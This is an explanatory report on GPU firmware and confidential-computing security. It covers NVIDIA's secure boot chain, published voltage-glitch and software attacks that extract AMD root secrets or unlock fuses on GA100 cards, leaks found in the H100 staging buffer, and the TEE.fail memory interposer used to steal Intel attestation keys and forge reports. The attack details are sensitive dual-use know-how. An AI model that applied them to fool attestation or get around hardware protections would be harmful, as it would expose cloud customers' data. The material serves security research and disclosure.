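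## Firmware and the keys fixed in the chip

Whoever controls a machine can replace its driver, but a GPU also runs its own software, called firmware, on small control processors. These processors start and manage the chip and protect the secret key used to prove the GPU's identity. An owner who could rewrite the firmware or copy the key could make the GPU report whatever they liked, so vendors try to prevent both.

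### Signatures, fuses and the root of trust

Most firmware is stored outside the processor that runs it, in a memory chip on the board or a file that comes with the driver. An attacker may be able to change it there, so the vendor signs it. To do this, the vendor computes a hash, a short number that serves as the file's fingerprint, and transforms it with a private key. The chip has access to the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them.

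RSA is a common signature method, and it works even with tiny numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the private key is 7. If the fingerprint is 5, the vendor calculates 5^7 = 78,125 and divides by 33. The remainder, 14, is the signature. The chip calculates 14^3 = 2,744 and divides by 33, which leaves 5, the same as the fingerprint. If someone alters the firmware and its fingerprint becomes 6, the numbers no longer match and the chip refuses to run it. Anyone could work out a private key this small, but real keys are hundreds of digits long.

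Secure boot repeats this check at each stage of start-up. The first processor to start runs the boot ROM, a short program that the manufacturer builds permanently into the chip. The boot ROM checks the first piece of firmware before running it, that firmware checks the next piece, and so on. Nothing checks the boot ROM itself. The boot ROM and the keys it relies on form the root of trust. A mistake in either undermines every later check, and the manufacturer cannot rewrite the boot ROM in chips it has already sold.

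Fuses store the information that differs from chip to chip. Each is a tiny electrical link that holds one bit, and blowing it changes the bit permanently. The manufacturer blows some fuses in the factory to record a secret unique to each chip, and others to switch off faulty or unwanted parts.

### What a signature guarantees

A signature guarantees only that firmware is authentic, meaning that it comes unaltered from the vendor, and only if the vendor keeps its private key secret and the chip checks the signature properly. Three other properties also affect whether firmware is trustworthy. It is readable if outsiders can study how it works, and correct if it has no mistakes that an attacker can exploit. Outsiders can rebuild it if the vendor publishes source code and tools that produce exactly the file the chip runs.

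NVIDIA's closed firmware is authentic but hard to read. Outsiders can try to decode the machine code, but there is a lot of it. The files for the main control processor in three generations of consumer cards take up 62 megabytes, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*.

Authentic firmware can also have security flaws. In *FACEB13D exploit* (2026), Krohn described a signed NVIDIA boot program with an overflow flaw, which lets input overwrite memory it should not reach. The chip ran the program because NVIDIA had signed it, but the signature could not prevent an attacker from exploiting the flaw.

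Readable firmware makes such mistakes easier to find. AMD published part of the firmware for its security processor in 2023. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reports that a researcher named Dohrmann then found several flaws, including typing errors and inadequate input checks. But unless outsiders can rebuild the shipped file from published code, they have to trust the vendor that the two match.

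### How a Hopper GPU starts

NVIDIA does not publish a full description of how its data-centre GPUs start. The most detailed outside account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University. They modified NVIDIA's open driver to record its exchanges with an H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents, a talk and a forum post.

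Three control processors matter here: the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP) and the Secure Processor, known as SEC2. Start-up appears to go as follows:

1. The FSP's boot ROM checks the signature on the FSP's firmware. Some systems also have a separate security chip, made by Microchip, that checks the same firmware.
2. The driver puts two signed files for the GSP into ordinary host memory. One is a loader, and the other is the resource manager, the program that will run the GPU. The driver sends the FSP the loader's address, hash, public key and signature.
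3. The FSP copies the loader and checks its signature.
4. The loader sets aside GPU memory for the resource manager, copies it there and checks it too.
5. The loader starts the resource manager, and the GSP takes over the management of the GPU.

An NVIDIA engineer wrote on the company's forum that the GSP then starts SEC2. This happens inside the chip, where Gu and colleagues could not observe it.

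An attacker who controls the host can alter both files while they are in host memory, but the signature checks should detect the changes. This protection depends on the FSP copying each file before checking it, since an attacker could otherwise swap the file between the check and the copy.

SEC2 holds the GPU's identity key, which is unique to each GPU and which NVIDIA burns into fuses at the factory. According to Gu and colleagues, no other processor can read this key. The GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign reports about itself. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode depends on this whole chain.

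Outsiders are not certain which processor does what. In a 2023 talk, NVIDIA said the FSP sets up the confidential mode and produces the reports, but in the company's patents SEC2 does both. The outside account is not entirely consistent either, because it gives SEC2 sole access to the identity key but ties that key's certificate to the GSP's boot ROM.

Gu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA has been moving functions from one processor to another. The driver's code suggests that on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, SEC2 can start the GSP, the reverse of the order on Hopper. They argue that the FSP and SEC2 are both inside the trusted part of the chip, so which of them does a job doesn't affect security. That is reasonable for a customer who has to trust the whole GPU anyway, but a tester needs to know which processor's firmware could expose the key.

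### How outsiders learned about the firmware

Volunteers did much of the early work. The Nouveau project writes free drivers for NVIDIA's cards, and the same community made Envytools, a set of reverse-engineering tools. According to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Provides A Surprise For Pascal GPU Owners Wanting Open-Source*, Nouveau's developers could work out for themselves how to start the hardware on Kepler cards, from 2012, and older ones. They also wrote their own firmware for some control processors.

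In *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs* (2017), Zhu, Kim and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin and the Technion in Israel used the volunteers' tools to show how dangerous unsigned firmware could be. On a card from the Fermi generation, which is older than Kepler, they added 4 kilobytes of their own code to 3 kilobytes of Nouveau's firmware. The altered firmware could read and write the CPU's memory, and the researchers found no trace of it when they searched CPU and GPU memory. An attacker would need administrator rights to install it, but not to use it afterwards. The researchers also confirmed that they could add simple code to NVIDIA's own firmware, but did not build the whole attack there.

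The same study tested PixelVault, an earlier proposal to keep encryption keys safe inside a GPU. Its designers had assumed that nobody could replace a running program once it was entirely in the chip's instruction cache. Zhu and colleagues found undocumented NVIDIA control registers that empty this cache, and used them to make the GPU load replacement code. PixelVault's designers had tested some of their assumptions by experiment, but those experiments could not rule out features they didn't know about.

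In September 2014, Andy Ritger of NVIDIA told Nouveau's developers in *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security* that some functions of the chip would now be available only to firmware that NVIDIA had signed. He called the restricted set "pretty small" but expected it to grow. In the slides *nouveau*, Red Hat engineer Airlie dates the start of signed firmware to the second generation of Maxwell chips, released that year.

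According to the project's page, *Nouveau*, users can change the clock speed of first-generation Maxwell cards, but there is "little hope" of this on second-generation Maxwell and later cards, because the firmware that controls it needs NVIDIA's signature. A card may run far below its full performance if its driver cannot raise the clock speed.

Signing also hindered the attack that Zhu and colleagues had demonstrated, because on Pascal, the generation after Maxwell, most control processors no longer let unsigned code reach physical memory. Signing protects users from malicious firmware, but it also stopped volunteers from writing their own.

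The driver source code that NVIDIA released in 2022 gave researchers another way to study the hardware, by changing the driver and observing how the hardware responded. Gu and colleagues traced the start-up sequence this way, much as Lin and colleagues had found the page tables. Joshua Bakita and James Anderson, at the University of North Carolina, have used similar methods to study how NVIDIA's GPUs schedule work from different programs.

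Nouveau now uses NVIDIA's closed firmware on newer cards. Ben Skeggs wrote most of the code for this, which arrived in Linux 6.7, according to Phoronix's *Nouveau NVIDIA GSP Firmware Support Merged For Linux 6.7*. The change should give users better control of clock speeds. But NVIDIA does not keep the firmware's interface stable between versions, so the developers planned to stay on one version for as long as possible. Researchers who work out how one version behaves may have to repeat some of the work for the next.

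### Voltage faults in AMD's secure processor

Someone who owns a chip can attack the signature check directly. A processor works reliably only within certain limits of voltage, temperature and clock speed. If the voltage drops briefly at the wrong moment, the processor may skip an instruction or get a wrong result. Causing such errors on purpose, known as fault injection, can make a chip accept firmware that the vendor never signed, even if the signature-checking code has no bugs.

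AMD's CPUs contain a small Arm processor, the AMD Secure Processor, that serves as their root of trust. It manages the keys that encrypt customers' virtual machines and signs the reports customers use to check that their machine is genuine. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), Buhren and Krachenfels, with two colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin, used voltage faults to make the Secure Processor's boot ROM accept their own public key, so that it ran firmware they had signed. The attack required about $42 of equipment and worked on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 server CPUs, all the generations that supported this kind of encryption at the time.

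Even with the best settings for the Zen 3 chip, only 6 of 4,653 attempts succeeded. But the equipment automatically restarted the machine and tried again, so an attempt succeeded every 46.5 minutes on average. The researchers needed less than four hours to prepare that machine.

They also extracted the secrets from which each chip derives its signing keys. On Zen 3, AMD had tried to limit the damage from flawed firmware by giving each version a different key. In simplified form, the boot ROM takes a secret from the fuses and applies a hash function to it

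255 − v times,

where v is the firmware's version number. Version 10 receives a secret that the boot ROM has hashed 245 times, and version 12 one that it has hashed 243 times. An attacker who breaks version 10 can hash its secret further to get those of older versions. But nobody can reverse the hash in practice, so the attacker cannot work back to version 12. After an update, customers can protect themselves by rejecting reports from the old version.

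The Berlin group could set their firmware's version number to 255. The boot ROM then passed on the secret without hashing it, and the researchers could derive the key for every possible version. These keys belong to a single chip, but an attacker can buy one AMD server CPU, extract its keys at home and use them to make a machine elsewhere look genuine. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave the researchers no official statement.

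Buhren and Krachenfels proposed deriving the key from a hash of the firmware instead of its version number. An attacker's firmware would then receive a different key, which would not let it impersonate AMD's firmware. But harmless updates would change the key too. The second key on NVIDIA's Hopper chips seems to follow the same principle, since it depends on measurements of the firmware. Deriving keys this way would not help if an attacker could read the secret fused into the chip.

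A chip can also try to detect the fault. The Berlin group cites a 2020 NVIDIA patent filing in which circuits with separate power supplies monitor each other's voltage. They consider this promising, but warn that some voltage drops might go undetected and that attackers can also cause faults with electromagnetic pulses.

In 2026, Shen and Qin at the Chinese Academy of Sciences extracted the root secret from a Zen 3 server CPU using only software, which a malicious cloud operator could run without opening the machine. A vendor may treat the Berlin result as out of scope because the usual threat model of confidential computing excludes physical attacks, but that reason does not apply to a software attack. Shen and Qin first exploited a boot ROM flaw that AMD had mentioned in a 2021 bulletin without technical details. They then found that AMD had protected the secret fuses against reading but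 not against writing, which was enough to reveal the secret. Neither their study nor the Berlin one covers Zen 4 or later.

### Factory limits on an NVIDIA GA100 card

The fuses in NVIDIA's chips can also be changed after the chips leave the factory. In *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (2026), Kate, an individual researcher, reported on 10 November that a voltage fault could lift factory limits on a card with NVIDIA's GA100 chip.

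NVIDIA has used the GA100 chip in almost 20 products, of which the A100 is the best known. NVIDIA blows fuses in the chip to disable faulty parts and to make more restricted products, such as the CMP 170HX, a card for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. One version of the card lets its owner use only 8 gigabytes of memory, although the package contains about 80.

The fault let Kate blow whichever fuses the owner chose. Nobody can cheaply restore a blown fuse, so in a safe design, blowing one should only add restrictions, which would be no use to the owner. On the GA100, however, blowing certain fuses removes restrictions.

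Antipov (2026), in *Один провал напряжения против заводской защиты NVIDIA*, an article on a Russian security news site, reports that nine of the ten 8-gigabyte cards Kate examined had 80 gigabytes of working memory, and the other had 64. The number of active multiprocessors rose from 70 to between 120 and 126. A retail A100 has 108, which allows NVIDIA to sell chips with some faulty multiprocessors.

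In one test of 16-bit arithmetic, the modified card performed 85.9 trillion operations per second, compared with 72.5 trillion for a retail A100. The claim that the card is faster than an A100 rests on this single benchmark, as Amir (2026) points out in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*. Kate had not tested some other features the method should unlock, including Multi-Instance GPU.

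Finding a successful fault took between 1 and 48 hours per chip. The attacker also has to modify the board's wiring, so a cloud customer could not do this remotely. Kate told NVIDIA about the weakness before publishing, and decided to publish after another researcher found it independently.

Krohn had already unlocked 64 gigabytes on a CMP 170HX by exploiting the flawed boot program. After running the mining card's firmware on an engineering sample of the A100, Krohn had concluded that the card's limits came from firmware and not from fuses. Such a test can show that firmware can impose the limits, but it cannot rule out that fuses also play a part in the mining card. Kate's method unlocked memory that the software methods had not reached, so firmware and fuses probably both contribute.

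The GA100 case is strong evidence that an owner with tools and a few days can undo limits that NVIDIA set in the factory, at least on this chip. It does not show that an owner could extract the identity key from a newer GPU, because extracting a key is a different task from undoing a limit, and the GA100 is older than NVIDIA's confidential computing, which began with Hopper.

It also doesn't show that the same fault would work on Hopper or Blackwell chips. They start up differently and may contain voltage detectors like those in NVIDIA's patent filing, though a patent does not prove that the company built them. But a weakness can persist across generations, as the Berlin attack on three generations of AMD chips shows. To find out, researchers would have to try voltage faults on the newer GPUs and risk damaging expensive hardware.

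## Nvidia confidential computing as outsiders have reconstructed it

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode is meant to keep a cloud customer's data and code secret from the machine's operator, even while the GPU is working on them. It combines signed firmware and a secret identity key, which do little for the customer on their own, with encryption and memory controls.

Older protections encrypt data on a disk or as it crosses a network. But a program usually has to decrypt data before it can compute with them, and anyone who controls the operating system can then read them from memory. Isolation alone does not stop the operator from reading the data, because the operator controls the page tables, virtual machines and MIG partitions that provide it.

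Nvidia's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) quotes a definition of confidential computing from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. The definition requires both a hardware-protected area and attestation, a signed report from the hardware about its identity and software. Without attestation, a customer could not tell a protected machine from an ordinary one whose operator only says it is protected.

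### Why the GPU needs a protected virtual machine

A GPU cannot provide this protection alone. Host memory holds the customer's data before it reaches the GPU, along with the keys the driver uses to communicate with the GPU. If the operator could read that memory, encrypting traffic between the host and the GPU would not keep the data secret.

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode works only with a CPU that can run a confidential virtual machine. AMD calls its version of this technology SEV-SNP, and Intel calls its version TDX. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the operator's software never receives, and blocks devices from reading that memory.

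The virtual machine and the GPU each have private memory that the other cannot access, so they exchange data through a staging buffer in ordinary memory that both can use. The operator can also read and change this buffer, so each side has to encrypt its data before putting it there.

This arrangement makes the GPU's security depend on the CPU's. The virtual machine holds all the data before the GPU does and fully controls the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine gains both. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu and colleagues cite twelve studies since 2022 that examined or broke AMD's and Intel's protections.

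### How a session works

The operator turns the mode on by changing a setting in a small memory chip attached to the GPU. The change takes effect at the next reset, when the GPU locks its memory until the firmware has wiped it. The firmware also sets up a firewall that blocks the host from most of the chip. The control processors then boot using the chain of signature checks described earlier.

Next, the driver in the virtual machine and the GPU System Processor (GSP) use Diffie-Hellman key exchange to agree on a secret over a connection that the operator can watch. Suppose both sides publicly agree on 2 and 11. The driver secretly picks 3, calculates 2^3 = 8 and sends 8. The GPU secretly picks 4, calculates 2^4 = 16, divides by 11 and sends the remainder, 5. The driver then calculates 5^3 = 125, and the GPU calculates 8^4 = 4,096. Both numbers leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 11, so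 4 is the shared secret. An eavesdropper sees only 2, 11, 8 and 5. Anyone could work out the secret from numbers this small, but nobody knows a practical way to do so with the much larger numbers used in practice.

The driver cannot tell from the exchange alone who is at the other end. An operator could intercept the exchange and agree on one secret with the driver and another with the GPU. The GPU's certificates and signed report, which come later in the session, have to rule this out.

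The two sides derive 44 session keys from the shared secret. Six protect messages, memory transfers and fault reports between the driver and the GSP, and another six protect commands to the Secure Processor, SEC2. The other 32 are for the copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU. Each of the H100's eight copy engines has four keys, because each direction of transfer has separate keys for privileged and ordinary software. An attacker who learned one key could therefore read only part of the traffic.

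The customer's data can now cross to the GPU. The sender encrypts each message with AES-GCM, a standard method that also produces a tag for detecting changes. Both sides count the messages and mix the count into the encryption, so two identical messages look different in the staging buffer. If the operator alters a message or resends an old one, the tag no longer matches and the receiver rejects the message.

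A copy engine decrypts the data into the protected region, which can take up about 90% of the GPU's memory. The GPU computes there on unencrypted data at full speed. Once a computing engine has used the protected region, the hardware blocks that engine from accessing any memory outside the region. A copy engine encrypts the results on their way out.

On the H100, only this access control protects the data in GPU memory. NVIDIA does not encrypt that data because the HBM chips sit in the same package as the processor, and NVIDIA considers them safe from common probing tools.

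Sources disagree about whether Blackwell added memory encryption. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the B100 did, but no cloud company yet offered that chip in confidential mode. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, write that access control alone still protects the memory, but they rely on the H100 study for that claim. Their own measurements on a Blackwell B300 fit either account. Matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of its normal speed and a memory test at 91%, and good hardware encryption might slow the chip no more than that.

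### The attestation report

The untrusted operator controls whether confidential computing mode is on, so the customer needs evidence that the operator turned it on. The customer's software generates a random number, then requests a report from the GPU. The GPU includes the number in the report and signs the report with its attestation key. The number prevents the operator from reusing an old report.

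The GPU's report has 64 records, each containing a hash of something the GPU measured, such as a piece of firmware or a setting. A separate block identifies the versions of the firmware and driver. The records that Gu and colleagues describe cover NVIDIA's firmware and the GPU's configuration, but not the program that the customer runs. The CPU produces its own report about the virtual machine, and a customer has to check the two reports together, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains for Intel's version.

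A program called a verifier checks the GPU's report. It can run inside the customer's virtual machine, or the customer can use NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. The checks go as follows:

1. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, so a tampered driver cannot supply a false one.
2. It asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
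3. It checks the signature on the report.
4. It downloads NVIDIA's reference values for that firmware and driver, checks the signature on those too, and compares them with the report.

If everything matches, the customer can put the GPU into its ready state, and CUDA programs can run. Customers on isolated networks can do the checks locally, but their copy of the revocation list may be out of date. Nertney also describes a policy step in the remote service that can accept known mismatches, so a pass does not necessarily mean every value matched.

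NVIDIA makes the GPU, issues the certificates, decides which ones to revoke and publishes the reference values. If the customer uses the remote service, NVIDIA also does the comparison. A valid report is therefore evidence only that the GPU is in a state NVIDIA approves of. If an attacker can get a genuine attestation key, the report isn't reliable evidence of that either.

### What the outside researchers could observe

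Much of this account comes from the IBM Research and Ohio State University group. Gu, Stephen and colleagues published a first version of the analysis in 2025 as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. The final version appeared in 2026 at MLSys, a conference on machine learning systems.

The researchers used modified versions of NVIDIA's open drivers, as they did for the start-up sequence, to record every command sent to the GSP. NVIDIA's development kit let them decode 1,588 types of command. The CUDA driver is closed, but it uses OpenSSL, a public encryption library, so they replaced the library with a modified copy that recorded each use of a key. They also wrote a CUDA program that accessed invalid memory to find out how the GPU reports faults. From the host, they could read the staging buffer as a malicious operator would.

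The researchers' server had two AMD EPYC processors and eight H100s, but its software could assign only one GPU to a confidential virtual machine. They tested two virtual machines with different versions of Linux and Nvidia's driver. They did not test Intel's version of confidential virtual machines.

One experiment measured how well the firewall hides the GPU's registers, the small storage locations that hold its settings and status. The researchers read all 4.2 million positions in the range the host uses to reach the registers. About 333,000 positions (7.94%) returned a nonzero value in ordinary mode, compared with 1,042 (0.02%) in confidential mode. Nearly all the other positions returned zero in confidential mode, so an outsider cannot tell whether a register is hidden or does not exist.

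This is a large reduction, but NVIDIA has not published what the remaining 1,042 positions contain. Gu and colleagues ask the company to explain what they do and why the host needs them. The scan only read the registers, so it does not show how many the host can change.

### Six routes into the GPU

The researchers found six routes that data take between the virtual machine and the GPU. They confirmed or suspected some exposure on five and could not see enough of the sixth to judge it.

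| Route | What the host can learn or might change | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Message headers and queue positions; it might repeat, reorder or drop commands | Encrypt the headers and positions |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Whether a transfer is large, from its timing | Make all transfers take equally long, or add noise |
| Memory fault reports | When a fault occurs | None; the risk is low |
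| Unified memory | SEC2's queue and completion signals; it might redirect the queue | Encrypt them |
| Memory wiping | The wipe commands; it might fake the completion signals | Protect the channel better |
| CUDA programs and data | Unknown | None |

#### Commands to the GSP

The driver sends commands to the GSP through a queue in the staging buffer. It encrypts the contents of each message but not the header or the positions that show which message comes next, so the host can see when the driver sends a command and when the GSP answers. The header also gives the number of slots a message takes up. Gu and colleagues report that if a message needs more than one slot, the host can work out the type of command "with high accuracy". They do not give a figure or show what this would reveal about a customer's work.

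The host can also change the queue positions. The researchers warn that this could make the GSP skip a command, repeat one or run commands out of order, but they do not report doing it. If the GSP's channel counts messages as NVIDIA describes, a repeated or misplaced message should fail its check, and the attacker would only halt the session.

#### Transfers and faults

The researchers looked for a timing leak by recording all 4,394 transfers through the GSP over one virtual machine's lifetime. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. An attacker could tell large transfers from small ones, but would learn much less than from the MIG attacks described earlier, which revealed information about a neighbour's language model.

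The GPU encrypts its fault reports, but a register that the host can read changes whenever a new report arrives. Faults are rare, so this reveals little.

#### Unified memory and wiping

Unified memory lets a program use the same addresses on the CPU and the GPU while the driver moves pages between them. In confidential mode, the driver uses SEC2 to set up 16 pairs of protected channels for these transfers. SEC2's own queue stays unencrypted in the staging buffer. An attacker could redirect SEC2 to false commands, but each command needs a valid signature, so SEC2 should reject them.

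In the 2025 version of their study, Gu and colleagues classified this weakness as denial of service, which confidential computing does not try to prevent. In the 2026 version, they reclassified it as a partial loss of integrity, meaning that an attacker might alter how the work runs. The earlier label fits the evidence better, because neither version shows SEC2 running anything it should not. The later label would be right if an attacker could make SEC2 repeat an old command with a valid signature, but neither version reports testing this.

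Memory wiping has a similar weakness with a clearer cause. SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it, so it has no protected way to signal to the driver that it has finished. A forged signal might cause the driver to reuse memory before the wipe is complete. With one customer per GPU, though, the leftover data would belong to that customer, and the GPU wipes its memory at a reset before anyone else can use it. The driver already has a key that could encrypt the wipe commands but does not use it, and the researchers guess that NVIDIA may do so later.

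#### CUDA

The CUDA route matters most because it carries the customer's programs, prompts and model weights, but outsiders know least about it. Gu and colleagues saw which session keys the closed CUDA driver requested, and inferred how it probably encrypts each kind of data. Their conference slides summarise the study as "GPU-CC secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". The claim about context rests on direct observation, but the claim about bulk data depends partly on inference.

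An experiment on Blackwell supports that inference. Yin and Wang switched off the CPU's encryption instructions inside the virtual machine, and the combined transfer speed in both directions fell from 40.4 to 5.5 gigabytes per second. That drop would be hard to explain if most of the data crossed unencrypted. But the test cannot show that CUDA encrypts everything it should. A tester could check this more directly by sending known data to the GPU and searching the staging buffer for it from the host.

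### NVIDIA's promises and the findings

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) sets out Nvidia's threat model for its confidential computing mode. The mode should withstand software attacks, attacks on the cryptography, attempts to bring back old software or data, and basic physical attacks, including devices inserted into the PCIe or memory connections to record traffic. The threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service.

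Nertney and Mandakolathur write in this white paper that the staging buffer "contains only encrypted data", but Gu and colleagues found readable headers and queue positions there. Nertney went further in the 2023 edition, writing that NVIDIA encrypts commands and synchronisation signals and that this prevents side-channel attacks on users' data. SEC2's commands and completion signals are exceptions to that claim.

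The practical harm appears small so far, since the researchers did not recover any prompts, model weights or customer code by these routes. But NVIDIA promises to protect against a malicious operator who reads the staging buffer, so it cannot dismiss the leak as outside its threat model.

The timing leak is harder to classify. The 2025 white paper's discussion of side channels covers remote management tools, debugging connections and performance counters, all of which the mode restricts or turns off. It does not mention the timing of transfers. The broader 2023 promise could cover the leak, but a customer who reads only the 2025 paper would not know whether NVIDIA considers it a flaw.

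Other findings do not contradict the threat model. An operator who corrupts the queue until the session stops has caused a denial of service, which cutting the power would do more easily. NVIDIA acknowledges that some registers stay open for managing the GPU. Opening the chip's package to reach the unencrypted memory would be a sophisticated physical attack.

Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team. Their paper includes no reply from the company and no record of any fixes.

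### Several GPUs together

A large model may not fit on one GPU, so many customers need several in the same protected session. The server in the H100 study did not support this. NVIDIA later added a mode called Protected PCIe, which gives a single virtual machine all eight GPUs in a Hopper server and the four switches that connect them.

In this mode, the GPUs encrypt their traffic with the CPU but not the traffic they send each other over NVLink. Gu and colleagues cite an NVIDIA talk that gives performance as the reason. Other tenants cannot read the NVLink traffic because they have no access to those GPUs or switches. But someone who could tap the links inside the server might read it, so findings about a single H100 do not apply to a group of them.

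NVIDIA's documents are inconsistent about whether NVLink traffic is encrypted. In 2023, Nertney listed NVLink among the connections that encryption would protect. The 2025 edition drops NVLink from that passage and states that Hopper's links are unencrypted in Protected PCIe mode, but it still says that everything entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted.

Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink, which according to NVIDIA lets its B200 and B300 servers support confidential computing on up to eight GPUs. Yin and Wang of Phala, a confidential computing company, published what they believe are the first outside measurements of this mode. The operator of a B300 server can divide its eight GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight and give each group to a different customer.

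When Yin and Wang ran two confidential virtual machines with two GPUs each, each machine could see only its own pair. The driver reported that NVLink encryption was on, and two GPUs in one virtual machine exchanged data at 510 gigabytes per second. A software bug prevented them from testing all eight GPUs together. They checked whether the mode worked and did not try to attack it, so their results don't show how well the encryption resists an attacker.

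Outside researchers found a gap in the attestation. The Fabric Manager, a program on the host, tells the switches where to send NVLink traffic. The customer can check the reports from the CPU and the GPUs, but not which version of the Fabric Manager is running or how it has configured the switches. If the encryption works, an operator who misdirected the traffic would receive only scrambled data and perhaps learn roughly how much the GPUs were exchanging, but outsiders have not yet tested this.

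### A direct link to replace the staging buffer

The staging buffer, which held most of the exposed information, also slows the system down. Yin and Wang found that a single program could send data to a B300 GPU at only 11 gigabytes per second in confidential mode, compared with 55 normally. Busy language models ran 13% to 28% slower, although one with light traffic slowed by only about 1%. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance, which is consistent with the light-traffic result but better than the others.

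A newer design called trusted I/O would remove the buffer. The CPU would check the GPU's identity and then let it read the virtual machine's private memory directly, and hardware would encrypt the PCIe link. This should close several of the leaks, because the driver would no longer have to leave queue headers in memory that the host can read. The timing of transfers might still be visible.

Nertney and Mandakolathur describe this Blackwell feature in one passage as an alternative that works with a compatible CPU, firmware and driver, and in another as something for the future. It was still unavailable when Gu and colleagues checked the notes for a later driver, version 590, in which both Hopper and Blackwell supported only staging buffers. Linux gained its first support for link encryption in February 2026, with more to follow.

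Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends confidential computing to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and NVIDIA promises in *Confidential AI Solutions* that it runs almost as fast as without encryption. No outside group seems to have published a security analysis of Rubin like the one of the H100. For now, customers must rely on NVIDIA's claim that no data is readable in transit within the rack, which is much like the claim it made about the H100's staging buffer.

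## Forged attestation when the attacker holds the machine

A customer of confidential computing cannot inspect the operator's machine, so they must rely on signed reports from its CPU and GPU. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could steal the key used to authenticate Intel's CPU reports. They then ran unprotected AI workloads that still passed NVIDIA's attestation, without stealing an NVIDIA key.

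### What a report can prove

NVIDIA's GPU attestation report covers only the chip, its firmware and its settings. Many descriptions of attestation suggest more broadly that a report proves that a genuine chip exists, that this chip has loaded approved software, and that the customer's workload ran on it. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes attestation as a way to verify that a workload is running unmodified on genuine protected hardware. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes it as a signed statement that the hardware ran the code the customer wanted.

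Suppose a hospital pays a small cloud company for a protected H100 to analyse patient records, but the company has only an ordinary GPU. The hospital sends a random number and asks for an attestation report. The company forwards the number to a genuine H100 that it rents elsewhere, and that GPU signs a report containing the number. The report passes the hospital's checks because the chip that signed it is genuine and runs approved firmware. The hospital then sends the records, and the company processes them on the ordinary GPU, where its staff can read everything.

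The random number stops the company from reusing an old report, but the company can still present a new one from another machine. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "proxy attack" for combining valid reports from different machines in this way.

The CPU's report is supposed to prevent this. It identifies the software that started in the confidential virtual machine, and that software can set up an encrypted session with the GPU and check the GPU's report itself. If the software works as intended, it will not send the records to an unprotected GPU. The hospital's trust in the GPU therefore depends on the CPU's report being genuine.

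Some researchers are trying to provide evidence about the workload as well. *PAL*M* (2026) describes a way to attest properties of large AI models. But it assumes that the H100 is trustworthy, and it excludes attackers who tap the memory or physically swap the GPUs.

### Recognising repeated data in encrypted memory

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik LLC, describes a 2025 attack on servers with DDR5, the newest type of server memory. The attack is named after "trusted execution environment", the industry's term for a protected area.

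The researchers built an interposer, a small board that sits between a memory module and its slot, and used an outdated logic analyser to record the signals passing through it. The equipment cost less than $1,000, and a hobbyist could assemble the board with tweezers and a soldering iron. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) described a similar attack and had given outsiders the impression that such a setup cost about $170,000.

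The interposer picks up only scrambled values because the CPU encrypts the virtual machine's data before writing it to memory. But the encryption on these server chips is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same scrambled value.

Suppose a program writes the four bits of a secret, one at a time, to the same address, and the interposer records the ciphertexts Q, K, Q, Q. The attacker cannot decrypt Q or K, but can tell that the second bit differs from the other three. The secret must therefore be 1011 or 0100, and learning any one bit reveals which.

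Intel's signing software works through its secret key a few bits at a time and looks up each group of bits in a table. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of the encrypted table entries and matched it against what the interposer recorded. They needed to observe only one signing operation to recover a key.

Encryption can avoid this weakness by changing with every write. The first version of Intel's SGX, which protects a single program, did this on consumer chips but covered at most 512 megabytes. The server version covers up to a terabyte and does not vary its encryption this way, because doing so across that much memory would slow the machine considerably.

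The attacker also has to control the operating system. The servers spread their data over at least 16 memory channels, and the interposer can monitor only one, so the researchers changed the operating system to put the data they wanted on that channel. The attack takes three minutes according to Goodin (2025) in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, but about 15 minutes according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual.

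### Which keys the researchers took

The most valuable key the researchers recovered was Intel's Provisioning Certification Key, which is used to certify the keys that sign a machine's reports. They extracted it from machines with Intel's highest rating, UpToDate, so requiring the latest patches would not have protected a customer. With this key, they could use any computer to sign a report with any content. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at the highest rating.

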